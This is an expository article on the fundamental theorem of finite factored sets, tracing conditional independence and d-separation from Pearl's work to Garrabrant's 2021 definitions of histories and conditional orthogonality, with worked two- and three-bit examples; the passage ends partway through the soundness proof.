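# The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets: conditional orthogonality and probabilistic independence

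## Before 2021: conditional independence and what graphs could say about it

The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets concerns finite sets that are products of independent components, as the four outcomes of two coin tosses are a product of the first toss and the second. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Scott Garrabrant (2021) proved that two variables on such a set are conditionally orthogonal, a purely combinatorial relation, exactly when they are conditionally independent under every probability distribution that treats the components as independent. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to infer from statistical data which variables come earlier in time, without deciding beforehand which variables there are.

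The theorem is modeled on a result from the late 1980s, when Judea Pearl, Thomas Verma and Dan Geiger, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved an equivalence of the same form for diagrams of arrows between variables. Understanding their result, and the difficulty that led Garrabrant to look for something other than arrows, requires some background in probability.

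### Variables as partitions

Let S be a finite set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. An event is a subset of S, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. A variable is usually defined as a function that assigns a value to each outcome. For questions of independence, all that matters about a variable is which outcomes share a value, so we can treat it as a partition of S. A partition divides S into non-overlapping, non-empty parts, here with one part for each value.

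The example throughout is a pair of bits, with outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first bit is the partition K = {{00, 01}, {10, 11}}, the second bit is L = {{00, 10}, {01, 11}}, and the partition M = {{00, 11}, {01, 10}} records whether the two bits match.

The common refinement of two partitions X and Y, written X ∨ Y, puts two outcomes in the same part when they agree on both X and Y. K ∨ L splits S into its four single outcomes. So does K ∨ M, since the first bit and whether the bits match together determine the second bit. X is a function of Y when the value of Y always determines the value of X. For example, M is a function of K ∨ L, and L is a function of K ∨ M.

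### Independence, with and without a condition

Two variables X and Y are independent if P(x ∩ y) = P(x) · P(y) for every part x of X and every part y of Y. Writing down a distribution over n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers in general, but only n if the bits are independent.

Conditional independence is the same idea with a third variable held fixed. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, in symbols X ⟂ Y | Z, if

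P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

for all parts x, y and z. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. Coin a lands heads three times in four, coin b one time in four. Let Z be the choice of coin, X the first toss and Y the second.

| First toss, second toss | Coin a | Coin b | Both coins together |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 9/32 | 1/32 | 10/32 |
| heads, tails | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
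| tails, heads | 3/32 | 3/32 | 6/32 |
| tails, tails | 1/32 | 9/32 | 10/32 |

The tosses are dependent when the coin is unknown. Each is heads with probability 1/2, so independence would give 8/32 for two heads, but the table has 10/32. A first head makes coin a more likely, which raises the chance of a second head. Within each column, the tosses are independent. For heads, heads and coin a, the left side of the definition is 12/32 · 12/32 and the right side is 9/32 · 16/32, and both equal 144/1024. The two sides are also equal for the other entries, so X ⟂ Y | Z.

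Conditioning can also create dependence. Let K and L be two fair, independent bits. Given that they match, knowing either bit determines the other. The two sides of the formula differ, since P(K = 0 and match) · P(L = 0 and match) is 1/16, while P(K = 0 and L = 0) · P(match) is 1/8.

Textbooks often write the definition as P(x | y ∩ z) = P(x | z), which means that someone who already knows z learns nothing more about x from y. The left side has P(y ∩ z) as its denominator and is undefined when that is zero, so a definition in this form needs an exception. *Dependence and Relevance* (Geiger and Heckerman, 1993) exempts every z with P(z) = 0, and *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of University of Oxford lecture notes, restricts the conditional form of plain independence to values with P(y) > 0. The product form needs no exception, because if P(z) = 0 both sides are zero and the equation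 holds. This matters when some variables are functions of others, since many combinations of values are then impossible and have probability zero under every distribution. The product form is also a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the single outcomes, which Garrabrant's proof relies on.

### Rules that independence obeys

Some conditional independences force others, whatever the distribution. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, took a few simple properties of this kind as a framework for much of statistical inference. In the version that later became standard there are four, the semigraphoid axioms:

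- Symmetry: if X ⟂ Y | Z, then Y ⟂ X | Z. Irrelevance runs both ways.
- Decomposition: if X ⟂ Y ∨ W | Z, then X ⟂ Y | Z. What is irrelevant as a whole is irrelevant in part.
- Weak union: if X ⟂ Y ∨ W | Z, then X ⟂ Y | Z ∨ W. Learning an irrelevant W does not make Y relevant.
- Contraction: if X ⟂ Y | Z and X ⟂ W | Z ∨ Y, then X ⟂ Y ∨ W | Z. If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant to anyone who has learnt Y, then the two are irrelevant together.

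Decomposition follows from summing the product equation for X and Y ∨ W over all the parts of W. For contraction, suppose the probabilities involved are positive. Then P(x | y ∩ w ∩ z) = P(x | y ∩ z) because X is independent of W given Y and Z, and this equals P(x | z) because X is independent of Y given Z.

Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, trace the four rules to Dawid, who had combined decomposition, weak union and contraction into one rule. In 1985 Pearl and Azaria Paz took the rules up as a logic of relevance and conjectured that they were complete, meaning that every other law of conditional independence would follow from them. Milan Studený refuted the conjecture, and by 1989 Pearl and colleagues thought it unlikely that any finite list of axioms would be complete. The rules also hold far outside probability. Verma and Pearl (2013),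 in *Causal Networks*, first printed in 1988, point out that a kind of dependency between the columns of a database obeys all four, as do most sensible definitions of "knowing Z makes X and Y irrelevant to each other".

Two further rules hold only sometimes. Intersection says that if X ⟂ Y | Z ∨ W and X ⟂ W | Z ∨ Y, then X ⟂ Y ∨ W | Z. Pearl and Paz called a system that obeys this rule and the other four a graphoid. Conditional independence obeys intersection when every combination of values has positive probability, but can fail to otherwise. In the simplest counterexample, X, Y and W all equal the same bit K. Once either Y or W is known, the other adds no information about X, but X is not independent of the pair.

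Composition is the converse of decomposition: if X ⟂ Y | Z and X ⟂ W | Z, then X ⟂ Y ∨ W | Z. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl 2013, also first printed in 1988) uses it for normal distributions, where it always holds. It fails in the example with two fair bits, where K is independent of L and of M separately, but L and M together determine K.

K and M in that example are independent if and only if the second bit is fair. Let the first bit be 0 with probability a, strictly between 0 and 1, and the second with probability b. The probability that the first bit is 0 and the bits match is ab. Independence requires this to equal a · (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)), and the equation simplifies to b = 1/2. K and L, by contrast, are independent for every choice of a and b. Much of what follows depends on the difference between independence that holds for all parameter values and independence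 that holds only for particular ones.

### Arrows and d-separation

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them, arranged so that no one can follow the arrows and return to the starting point. Each node stands for a variable. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and those that one can reach from it along arrows are its descendants. A distribution fits the graph if it is the product, over all variables, of the probability of each variable given its parents:

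P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

A graph together with such a distribution is a Bayesian network. Missing arrows correspond to independences, and three small patterns explain which.

In the chain rain → wet → slip, rain makes the pavement wet and the wet pavement makes John slip. Rain and slipping are dependent, but independent given the state of the pavement. In the fork sensor A ← burglary → sensor B, a burglary sets off both sensors. The sensors are dependent, but independent given whether there was a burglary. The two tosses of an unknown coin also form a fork. In the collider rain → wet ← pipe, rain and a broken pipe both wet the pavement. These two causes are independent, but become dependent once we know the pavement is wet. Evidence of a broken pipe then makes rain less likely, because the pipe explains the water. Evidence of an effect further down, such as news that someone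 slipped, also makes the two causes dependent.

Pearl combined the patterns into one criterion, d-separation. Let X, Y and Z be disjoint sets of nodes. A path between X and Y, which may run along arrows or against them, is active given Z if two conditions hold:

- every collider on the path is in Z or has a descendant in Z;
- every other node on the path is outside Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if no path between them is active.

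Geiger and Heckerman extend the burglary story to a network of five nodes. Burglary has arrows to sensor A and sensor B, both sensors have arrows to an alarm, and the alarm has an arrow to a police patrol. The two sensors together d-separate the patrol from the burglary, since every path between them passes through a sensor that is not a collider on that path. This independence was not one of the assumptions used to build the network. Burglary alone d-separates the sensors from each other, but burglary and patrol together do not, because the patrol is a descendant of the alarm, which is a collider between the sensors. None of these checks uses probabilities. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl 2013, first printed in 1989) gives an algorithm that finds all d-separated nodes in time proportional to the number of arrows.

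### The theorem of 1988

Geiger and colleagues state the central result in the same paper. Let D be a directed acyclic graph, and let X, Y and Z be disjoint sets of its nodes. Then Z d-separates X from Y in D if and only if X ⟂ Y | Z in every distribution that fits D.

The implication from the graph to the probabilities is called soundness. Verma and Pearl published the proof in 1988, after a 1986 technical report by Verma. It uses induction on the number of variables, removing the last variable in an ordering that respects the arrows. Independences that do not mention this variable hold by the induction hypothesis. The proof derives the others by using the semigraphoid axioms to combine two facts: the last variable is independent of the earlier ones given its parents, and certain independences hold among the earlier variables. It uses no other properties of probability, so soundness holds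 for every relation that satisfies these four axioms.

Completeness is the converse, and Geiger and Pearl proved it in the same year. It says that whenever Z fails to d-separate X from Y, some distribution fits the graph and makes X and Y dependent given Z. To construct one, they take an active path between X and Y with as few colliders as possible and delete every arrow except those on the path and those that lead from its colliders down to Z. They then define a normal distribution on the remaining graph, using a small non-zero number ρ. Two variables have correlation ρˡ if a path of length l without colliders joins them, and correlation zero otherwise. Two variables in a normal distribution are conditionally independent only if a certain determinant is zero. Here the determinant is a power of ρ, so X and Y are dependent given Z.

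Normal variables take infinitely many values, so this proof left open whether completeness also holds for variables with finitely many values. In *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (2013, first printed in 1995), Meek credits Geiger, Verma and Pearl with settling the question in 1990.

The theorem is about independence in every distribution on a graph, but data come from one distribution, and an independence there need not correspond to a d-separation. In the example of the two bits, the graph is K → M ← L. An arrow joins K and M, so nothing d-separates them, but they are independent if the second bit is fair. This does not contradict the theorem, because a biased second bit gives a distribution on the same graph in which K and M are dependent. An investigator who had only the fair case would find an independence that the graph does not account for. The usual remedy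 is to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the distribution comes from the graph's structure rather than from a coincidence of parameters. A graph whose d-separations are exactly the independences of a distribution is a perfect map of it.

Geiger and Pearl showed that every graph has at least one faithful distribution. For variables with finitely many values, Meek showed that the faithfulness assumption fails with probability zero if the parameters are drawn from a smooth distribution. Each independence that the graph does not entail holds only where the parameters satisfy some non-trivial polynomial equation, such as b = 1/2 in the example of the bits. There are finitely many of these equations, and the solutions of each have volume zero in the space of parameters. Meek was cautious about applying this result to learning from samples, where a near-coincidence is hard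 to tell from an exact one, and suggested that near violations are the real issue.

Like the 1988 theorem, Garrabrant's 2021 theorem equates a combinatorial relation with independence in every distribution in a family.

### When one variable is a function of others

All of this assumes that the nodes have already been chosen. Garrabrant objects that Pearl's methods infer order in time from statistics plus a prior choice of variables, and that this choice can be wrong, as when a doctor misidentifies a symptom. One could try to avoid the choice by including every variable that the outcomes allow, which means every partition of S. But even four outcomes have fifteen partitions, and many of them are functions of one another, which graphs represent poorly.

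Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, whose more general theorem contains the one on d-separation as a special case, give a simple example. Let X be a vector of n numbers and Y their mean. Let W be the mean plus independent noise, such as the reading of an imprecise instrument. Three facts hold:

- X ⟂ W | Y, because the instrument responds to the mean alone, and anyone who knows the mean learns nothing more about the reading from the full vector.
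- Y ⟂ W | X, because the vector already fixes the mean.
- W is not independent of X ∨ Y, because the reading does depend on the mean.

If intersection held, the first two facts would imply that the third is false. The distribution can violate intersection because most combinations of a vector and a mean are impossible. But d-separation obeys intersection in every directed acyclic graph, as Pearl and colleagues note, so no such graph on these three nodes is a perfect map. The natural candidate, X → Y → W, misses Y ⟂ W | X, while Y ← X → W captures that independence but misses X ⟂ W | Y. The failure is not due to a special parameter value, and it persists however one varies the distribution of the vector or the noise.

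Variables can have a perfect map even when one is a function of the others. With two biased bits, for example, K → M ← L is a perfect map of K, L and M, where K and L determine M. Determinism causes problems when another variable depends on the determined one, as the reading depends on the mean.

Pearl and colleagues knew of the problem and partly repaired it with D-separation, with a capital D, which adds a third condition for an active path, that Z must not functionally determine any node on it. Garrabrant and colleagues write that even this does not cover the example of the mean, but that seems too strong. If the endpoints of a path count as nodes on it, the vector does D-separate the mean from the reading under the 1989 wording, because the vector determines the mean, which is an endpoint of the path between them.

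The repair solves only part of the problem, because it allows a node to be a function of its parents but does not cover determination against the direction of the arrows. Suppose we add to K → M ← L a noisy copy of the first bit, Q, with an arrow from K. Since L and M together determine K, K ⟂ Q | L ∨ M. The graph's assumptions do not imply this independence. They would also hold if M recorded whether both bits are 1, and in that case L = 0 and M = "no" would not determine K. Such relations are common among all the partitions of a set. Here, any two of K, L and M determine the third, and nothing about the partitions themselves identifies one of the three as the effect.

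## 2021: factored sets, histories and conditional orthogonality

To single out one of K, L and M as the effect, we need more structure on the set of outcomes. In a finite factored set, this structure is a list of components that vary freely and together fix the outcome. Garrabrant presented the idea in May 2021 at *Finding the Right Abstractions*, a summit on AI safety and applied category theory. According to Hirsh's summary of the summit, it grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Topos Institute. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript of the talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, on 23 May, and Garrabrant gave a second talk that month to readers of the forum LessWrong. He then worked out the definitions and proofs in a series of posts. MIRI's *September 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced that the main part of the series was complete and that the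 paper was on the preprint server arXiv.

### Factorizations

A partition is trivial if it has only one part. A factorization of S is a set B of non-trivial partitions of S such that choosing one part from each partition always picks out exactly one element of S. The partitions in B are the factors. A finite factored set F = (S, B) is a finite set S together with a factorization B of S.

For the two bits, {K, L} is a factorization because each combination of values for the first and second bits gives exactly one outcome. {K} is not, because K = 0 leaves both 00 and 01 possible. {K, L, M} is not one either, because no outcome has K = 0, L = 0 and bits that differ.

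Garrabrant stresses the symmetry between partitions and factorizations. A partition presents S as a disjoint union of its parts, and a factorization presents S as a product of its factors. John Wentworth, commenting on the second talk in *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary*, suggests thinking of a factored set as a set with a coordinate system. Each factor is a coordinate, each element has a unique list of coordinate values, and every possible list belongs to some element. Any other partition is a function of the coordinates.

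The size of S is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors. All parts of a factor also have the same size, since each contains one element for every combination of values of the other factors. These two facts are enough to find every factorization of a set with four elements. Either a single factor has four parts, or two factors have two parts each. Only three partitions divide four elements into two pairs, and for the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 these are K, L and M. Any two of them form a factorization, so there are four in all:

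- {K ∨ L}, a single factor with one part for each outcome;
- {K, L}, the first bit and the second bit;
- {K, M}, the first bit and whether the bits match;
- {L, M}, the second bit and whether the bits match.

In his talk, Garrabrant used the numbers 0 to 3 and the distinctions between small and large, even and odd, and inner and outer. These distinctions are K, L and M if we read the pairs of bits as binary numbers.

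The number of factorizations is 1 if the size of the set is prime, but it grows quickly for other sizes. A set of six elements has 61. One of them has a single factor. Each of the others corresponds to a way of placing the elements in a grid with two rows and three columns, ignoring the order of the rows and columns, which gives 6!/(2! · 3!) = 60. Eight elements have 1,681 factorizations, and twelve have more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these numbers, and he added one in April 2021.

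### Combining two elements

Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once, so for any set C of factors and any elements s and t, exactly one element agrees with s on every factor in C and with t on every other factor. We write χ_C(s, t) for this element. Garrabrant calls χ the chimera function.

Suppose the factors are K and L, and let C = {K}. Then χ_C(00, 11) takes its first bit from 00 and its second bit from 11, so it is 01. The result depends on the factorization. If the factors are K and M, the same C gives χ_C(00, 11) = 00, because the result still takes its first bit from 00 but must now have matching bits, as 11 does.

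Two combinations in succession can amount to a single one. Let A be the set of factors that belong to both C and D. Then

χ_A(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t).

The inner combination keeps the values of s on D and replaces the rest with those of t. The outer one keeps these values on C and replaces the rest with those of t. Only the factors in both C and D still have the values of s.

### Histories and orthogonality

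A set C of factors determines a partition X if any two elements that agree on every factor in C lie in the same part of X. Equivalently, the chimera function's value χ_C(s, t) always lies in the same part of X as s, so changing an element's values on factors outside C never moves it to a different part of X. The history of X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.

When the factors are K and L, the history of K is {K}, the history of L is {L}, and the history of M is {K, L}. K alone does not determine M, because 00 and 01 have the same first bit but only 00 has matching bits. Similarly, L alone does not determine M. The trivial partition has an empty history because determining a constant requires no information.

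A factor belongs to a partition's history even if it helps determine the part for only some elements. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022) illustrates this with eight figures that differ in color, shape and fill. In one partition, all the blue figures lie in the same part, but an orange figure's part depends on its shape. The history is therefore {color, shape}.

"Smallest" here means contained in every other set that determines X, which is a stronger condition than having the fewest members. To prove that such a set exists, suppose C and D both determine X, and let A be the set of factors they share. For any s and t, χ_D(s, t) lies in the same part of X as s, because D determines X. Similarly, χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t) lies in the same part as χ_D(s, t), because C determines X. By the identity above, χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t) equals χ_A(s, t), so χ_A(s, t) lies in the same part as s, and A determines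 X too. Since the full set B determines every partition and S has only finitely many factors, the intersection of all the sets that determine X also determines X.

The argument requires a factorization, which guarantees that every combination of coordinate values exists. If we treated K, L and M all as coordinates, L would determine the second bit, and so would K and M together. But {L} and {K, M} share no members, so there would be no smallest set contained in every set that determines the bit.

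Two partitions X and Y are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Equivalently, we can divide the factors into two groups so that X is a function of one group and Y is a function of the other. The table gives the histories for all four factorizations of the two-bit set.

| Factors | History of K | History of L | History of M | Orthogonal pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, L | {K} | {L} | {K, L} | K and L |
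| K, M | {K} | {K, M} | {M} | K and M |
| L, M | {L, M} | {L} | {M} | L and M |
| K ∨ L | {K ∨ L} | {K ∨ L} | {K ∨ L} | none |

Whether two partitions are orthogonal thus depends on the factorization. The same set of outcomes can be factored into K and L, which makes M a derived quantity, or into K and M, which makes L the derived quantity.

From here on, the factors are K and L unless stated otherwise. With these factors, K and M are not orthogonal, although they are independent when the second bit is fair. Histories do not involve probabilities, so they are the same whether or not the second bit is fair. Garrabrant's theorem concerns all product distributions, which are the distributions under which the factors are independent, including those with a biased second bit.

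Garrabrant and colleagues later described the same relation in terms of random variables. They call the factors' values "background variables", treat the history of X as the sources of randomness that X depends on, and call orthogonality "structural independence".

The first talk also gives a larger example, the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The rules are deterministic, so the initial board determines every later state, and Garrabrant takes the state of each initial cell as a factor. The state of a cell one step later is a partition whose history consists of nine initial cells. At later steps the history is a larger square of initial cells, and Garrabrant built small patterns to check that every cell in the square can affect the later state. The states of two cells, at any times, are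 orthogonal if their squares do not overlap. He compares histories to past light cones, and defines X as before Y when h(X) is contained in h(Y).

### What conditioning on an event requires

Suppose we know that the outcome lies in some event E. If we defined the history of X given E, written h(X | E), as the smallest set of factors that determines X among the elements of E, we would face two problems.

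Let E = {00, 11}, the event that the bits match. Within E, {K} and {L} each determine K, because either bit determines the other. Their intersection is empty, and the empty set does not determine K, so there is no smallest set that does, and the history would not exist. Garrabrant used this example in the second talk to explain why he needed a further requirement.

The other problem can arise even when a smallest set exists. Let E = {00, 01, 10}, the event that at least one bit is 0. Within E, the smallest sets that determine K and L are {K} and {L}, respectively. These sets are disjoint, so K and L would count as orthogonal given E. But they are dependent given E unless one of the bits is certain in advance, because if the first bit is 1, the second must be 0.

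In both cases the event rules out some combinations of K and L, although it allows each of the values involved separately. Garrabrant therefore defines h(X | E) as the smallest set H of factors that meets two requirements:

- Determination: any two elements of E that agree on every factor in H lie in the same part of X.
- Disintegration: if s and t are in E, then χ_H(s, t) is also in E.

The name disintegration comes from Garrabrant and colleagues, who say that H disintegrates E when E is the product of its projection onto H and its projection onto the other factors. A projection keeps only the chosen coordinates, so the projections of E = {00, 11} onto K and L each contain both 0 and 1. Their product contains all four outcomes, but E contains only two, so {K} does not disintegrate E. The chimera function gives the same answer, because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of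 11 produces 01, which is outside E.

Garrabrant describes disintegration as a test that two people can run in parallel. One sees only the values of the factors in H and decides whether they are compatible with E. The other does the same for the remaining factors. If H disintegrates E and both answer yes, the outcome must be in E. If E is the event that the bits match, someone who sees K = 0 and someone who sees L = 1 would both answer yes, although the outcome 01 is not in E.

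The definition of X's history requires H to disintegrate E, even though this condition concerns only E and H and does not involve X. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) gives a probabilistic reason for the requirement. If the factors are independent, E has positive probability and H disintegrates E, then the factors in H remain independent of the others after we condition on E. If H does not disintegrate E, then E contains elements s and t for which χ_H(s, t) is outside E. Given E, the values of s on H are possible and so are the values of t on the other factors, but the combination is impossible. The factors in H and the other factors are therefore dependent given E whenever s and t have positive probability. A history that included only some of these factors could then omit factors that become dependent on the included ones when we condition on E.

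Only the empty set and {K, L} disintegrate E = {00, 11}, the event that the bits match. The empty set determines neither K nor L on E, so h(K | E) = h(L | E) = {K, L}. M is constant on E, so its history given E is empty, although its unconditional history is {K, L}. K and L also both have history {K, L} given that at least one bit is 0, which removes the problem with the simpler definition.

Conditioning can also remove a single factor from a history. Given K = 0, the history of K is empty and the history of M is {L}, since M now depends only on the second bit.

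### Why the smallest set exists

The earlier proof carries over with one additional step. Together, the two requirements mean that for all s and t in E, the element χ_H(s, t) is in E and in the same part of X as s. Suppose C and D both satisfy this condition, and let A again be the set of factors they share. For any s and t in E, let u = χ_D(s, t). Then u is in E and in the same part of X as s. Since u and t are both in E, the condition for C implies that χ_C(u, t) is in E and in the same part of X as u, and therefore as s. But χ_C(u, t) equals χ_A(s, t), so A satisfies both requirements.

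Without disintegration, u might fall outside E, and the condition for C would then give no information about u. For example, suppose E is the event that the bits match, with C = {K}, D = {L}, s = 00 and t = 11. Then u takes its first bit from t and its second from s, so u = 10, which is outside E because its bits differ.

The set of all factors always meets both requirements, so at least one set qualifies. Since there are finitely many factors, the intersection of all qualifying sets also qualifies, and it is the smallest.

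If a set of factors determines X on the whole of S, any larger set of factors does too. For histories given an event, however, adding a factor to a set that meets the requirements can violate disintegration. Given that the bits match, for example, the empty set and {K, L} both meet the requirements for M, but {K} does not. Garrabrant proves that the union of two sets that meet the requirements also meets them.

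### Conditional orthogonality

X and Y are orthogonal given an event E if h(X | E) and h(Y | E) share no factors. They are orthogonal given a partition Z if they are orthogonal given every part of Z. If Z is the trivial partition, its only part is S, and the definition reduces to plain orthogonality.

K and L are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given M, because both have the history {K, L} whether the bits match or differ. This corresponds to a collider in a graph.

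A partition X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when its history given Y is empty. This happens exactly when X is constant on each part of Y, which means that X is a function of Y. Functional dependence therefore needs no separate rule, whichever partitions are factors.

This lets factored sets represent the example of a vector, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean, which no graph on those three variables could represent fully. The factors are the individual numbers in the vector and the noise, each assumed to have finitely many possible values.

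- Given the mean, the history of the vector contains only factors for the numbers, and the history of the reading contains only the noise. The vector and the reading are orthogonal given the mean.
- Given the vector, the mean is constant and has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the reading.
- With no condition, the histories of the vector and the reading overlap, so the reading is not orthogonal to the vector and the mean together.

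These results match the three facts about independence in that example.

The factors of a factored set must be able to vary freely, but the variables of interest can still depend on one another because they can be functions of shared factors. The earlier example, two tosses of a coin picked at random from a pair with different biases, can be modelled with five binary factors: which coin it is, how the first toss would land with coin a, how it would land with coin b, and the same two results for the second toss. The history of each toss consists of the choice of coin and that toss's result with each coin. Both histories include the choice of coin, so the tosses are not orthogonal. Given coin a, the history of each toss contains only its result with coin a, and given coin b, only its result with coin b. The tosses are therefore orthogonal given the coin. Garrabrant and colleagues turn any directed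 acyclic graph into a factored set in this way, with one factor for each node and each combination of values of its parents.

Conditioning has a similar effect in the Game of Life. In Garrabrant's illustration, two later cells have histories that share exactly two initial cells. The later cells become orthogonal given the states of those two initial cells.

### Three independent bits

Let S consist of the eight outcomes of three bits, with the bits R, T and U as factors. R ∨ T and R ∨ U each record two bits. Their histories, {R, T} and {R, U}, share R, so R ∨ T and R ∨ U are not orthogonal to each other.

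The pairs are orthogonal given R. When R = 0, the first pair varies only with T and the second only with U. The event R = 0 restricts R but leaves T and U free, so {T} and {U} both disintegrate it. The histories given R = 0 are therefore {T} and {U}, which are disjoint. The same argument applies when R = 1.

In that example, each pair depends on the same remaining bit in both parts of R, but the bit can differ between the parts. For instance, let X copy T when R = 0 and U when R = 1, and let Y do the reverse.

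| Condition | X is equal to | History of X | Y is equal to | History of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | T or U, depending on R | {R, T, U} | U or T, depending on R | {R, T, U} |
| R = 0 | T | {T} | U | {U} |
| R = 1 | U | {U} | T | {T} |

Without a condition, X and Y have the same history. Given either value of R, their histories are disjoint, so X and Y are orthogonal given R. The definition compares their histories separately for each value of R because T and U are each in the history of X for one value and in the history of Y for the other. If it pooled the histories across both values first, X and Y would both have {T, U} and would wrongly count as not orthogonal given R.

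The condition must hold in every part. Suppose X switches between T and U as before, but Y always copies U. Given R = 0, the histories of X and Y are {T} and {U}. Given R = 1, both are {U}, so X and Y are not orthogonal given R.

Probabilities agree with the table. Let R be 0 with probability r, and let T and U be 1 with probabilities p and q. For either value of R, one of X and Y is T and the other is U, so they are independent given R whatever the values of p, q and r. Without the condition, the probability that X and Y are both 1 is pq, and

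P(X = 1) · P(Y = 1) − pq = r(1 − r)(p − q)².

So if R is not certain in advance, X and Y are independent only when p = q. As with K and M, this independence comes from a coincidence of parameters, and the histories of X and Y overlap even then.

The example also shows that histories can record more than arrows do. In a graph with arrows from R, T and U to both X and Y, the path X ← T → Y is active given R, so R does not d-separate X from Y. The arrows show that T affects both variables, but not that it affects them under different conditions. The smaller graph X ← R → Y represents the independence, but only by leaving out T and U.

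## The theorem of 2021 and its proof

In the three-bit example, histories were disjoint exactly when independence held for every choice of parameters. Garrabrant proved that this correspondence holds for all partitions in every finite factored set. One direction of the proof is a short calculation with probabilities, and the other replaces the probabilities with unknowns and uses the way polynomials factor.

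### Product distributions

For an element s of S and a factor b, let [s]_b be the part of b that contains s. A probability distribution P on S is a product distribution on F = (S, B) if

P({s}) = ∏ P([s]_b) for every s in S,

where the product runs over all factors b in B. Garrabrant's own term is a probability distribution on F. To choose one, we choose probabilities for the parts of each factor separately and multiply them. A factor with n parts contributes n − 1 free numbers.

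Two bits with factors K and L need two numbers, p = P(K = 1) and q = P(L = 1), and the four outcomes then have these probabilities:

- P(00) = (1 − p)(1 − q)
- P(01) = (1 − p)q
- P(10) = p(1 − q)
- P(11) = pq

Specifying an arbitrary distribution on four outcomes takes three numbers, while a product distribution on two bits takes only two, so most distributions are not product distributions. Suppose 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2. Both bits are then fair, but a product distribution with fair bits would give every outcome probability 1/4. K and L are therefore dependent under this distribution, even though they are orthogonal. Orthogonality has no consequences for distributions that are not product distributions.

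### The statement

Garrabrant's paper lists the fundamental theorem as its Theorem 3. Let F = (S, B) be a finite factored set, and let X, Y and Z be partitions of S. Then X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

for every product distribution P on F and all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z.

The equation is the product form of conditional independence. X, Y and Z can be any partitions. They need not be factors, some may be functions of others, and two may be the same. If X and Y are the same partition and x = y, the equation becomes P(x ∩ z)² = P(x ∩ z) · P(z), so P(x ∩ z) is either 0 or P(z). If every outcome has positive probability, X must therefore be constant on z. This agrees with the earlier result that X is orthogonal to itself given Z exactly when X is a function of Z.

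### What "every product distribution" does

K and M, the first bit and whether the bits match, show why the theorem needs all the product distributions. The event that K = 0 and the bits match contains only the outcome 00, so

P(K = 0 and match) = (1 − p)(1 − q),

P(K = 0) · P(match) = (1 − p) · (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Subtracting the second line from the first and taking out 1 − p leaves (1 − q) − pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) in the other bracket. This simplifies to p(1 − q) − pq, or p(1 − 2q). Therefore

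P(K = 0 and match) − P(K = 0) · P(match) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

The difference is zero for every p when q = 1/2, which is the familiar case of a fair second bit. It is also zero when p is 0 or 1, since a bit that is certain is independent of everything. For any other values, K and M are dependent. For example, the difference is 1/8 when p = 1/2 and q = 1/4. By the theorem, one such distribution is enough to show that K and M are not orthogonal, which agrees with the overlap between their histories, {K} and {K, L}.

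Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the same point with two coins, but they bias the wrong one. They claim that if the first coin lands on one side 51 percent of the time, it is no longer independent of whether the coins match. By the formula, biasing only the first coin preserves independence, because the factor 1 − 2q is still zero. Biasing the second coin by the same amount does break the independence, though the difference is only 0.005 when the first coin is fair.

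The theorem quantifies over the product distributions of one fixed factorization, and a different factorization of the same set has a different family of product distributions. If the factors are K and M, then K and M are orthogonal, and they are independent under every product distribution. If K ∨ L is the only factor, every distribution on the four outcomes is a product distribution, so the theorem describes the independences that hold under all distributions. X and Y are independent given Z under all distributions only if, within each part of Z, at least one of them is constant.

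These families overlap. The uniform distribution belongs to the families of all four factorizations of the two-bit set. Every distribution with independent bits and a fair second bit belongs to both the family for K and L and the family for K and M. So even if we know a distribution completely, we may not be able to tell which factorization is right, or whether K and M are orthogonal.

If we know the factorization and a single product distribution makes X and Y dependent given Z, then X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, but independence given Z in a single product distribution does not imply that they are orthogonal given Z. Garrabrant needs a further assumption, like faithfulness, to infer a structure from one observed distribution.

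### From orthogonality to independence

Soundness is the claim that orthogonality implies independence in every product distribution. Garrabrant proved it in 2021 by a calculation with polynomials, and Garrabrant and colleagues do the same calculation directly with probabilities.

Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, and fix a part z of Z. Let C be the history of X given z, and let D be the set of all other factors. D meets both requirements in the definition of a history for Y:

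- Determination: the history of Y given z shares no factor with C, so it lies inside D. The factors in that history determine Y within z, and a larger set of factors still does.
- Disintegration: C disintegrates z, and the definition treats C and D alike, so D disintegrates z too.

Let z_C and z_D be the projections of z onto C and D. Since z is the product of these projections, an outcome lies in z exactly when its values on C are in z_C and its values on D are in z_D. Within z, the values on C determine whether the outcome is in x, and the values on D determine whether it is in y. Each of the four events in the equation is therefore defined by one condition on C and one on D.

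| Event | Condition on the factors in C | Condition on the factors in D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | in z_C | in z_D | γδ |
| x ∩ z | in (x ∩ z)_C | in z_D | αδ |
| y ∩ z | in z_C | in (y ∩ z)_D | γβ |
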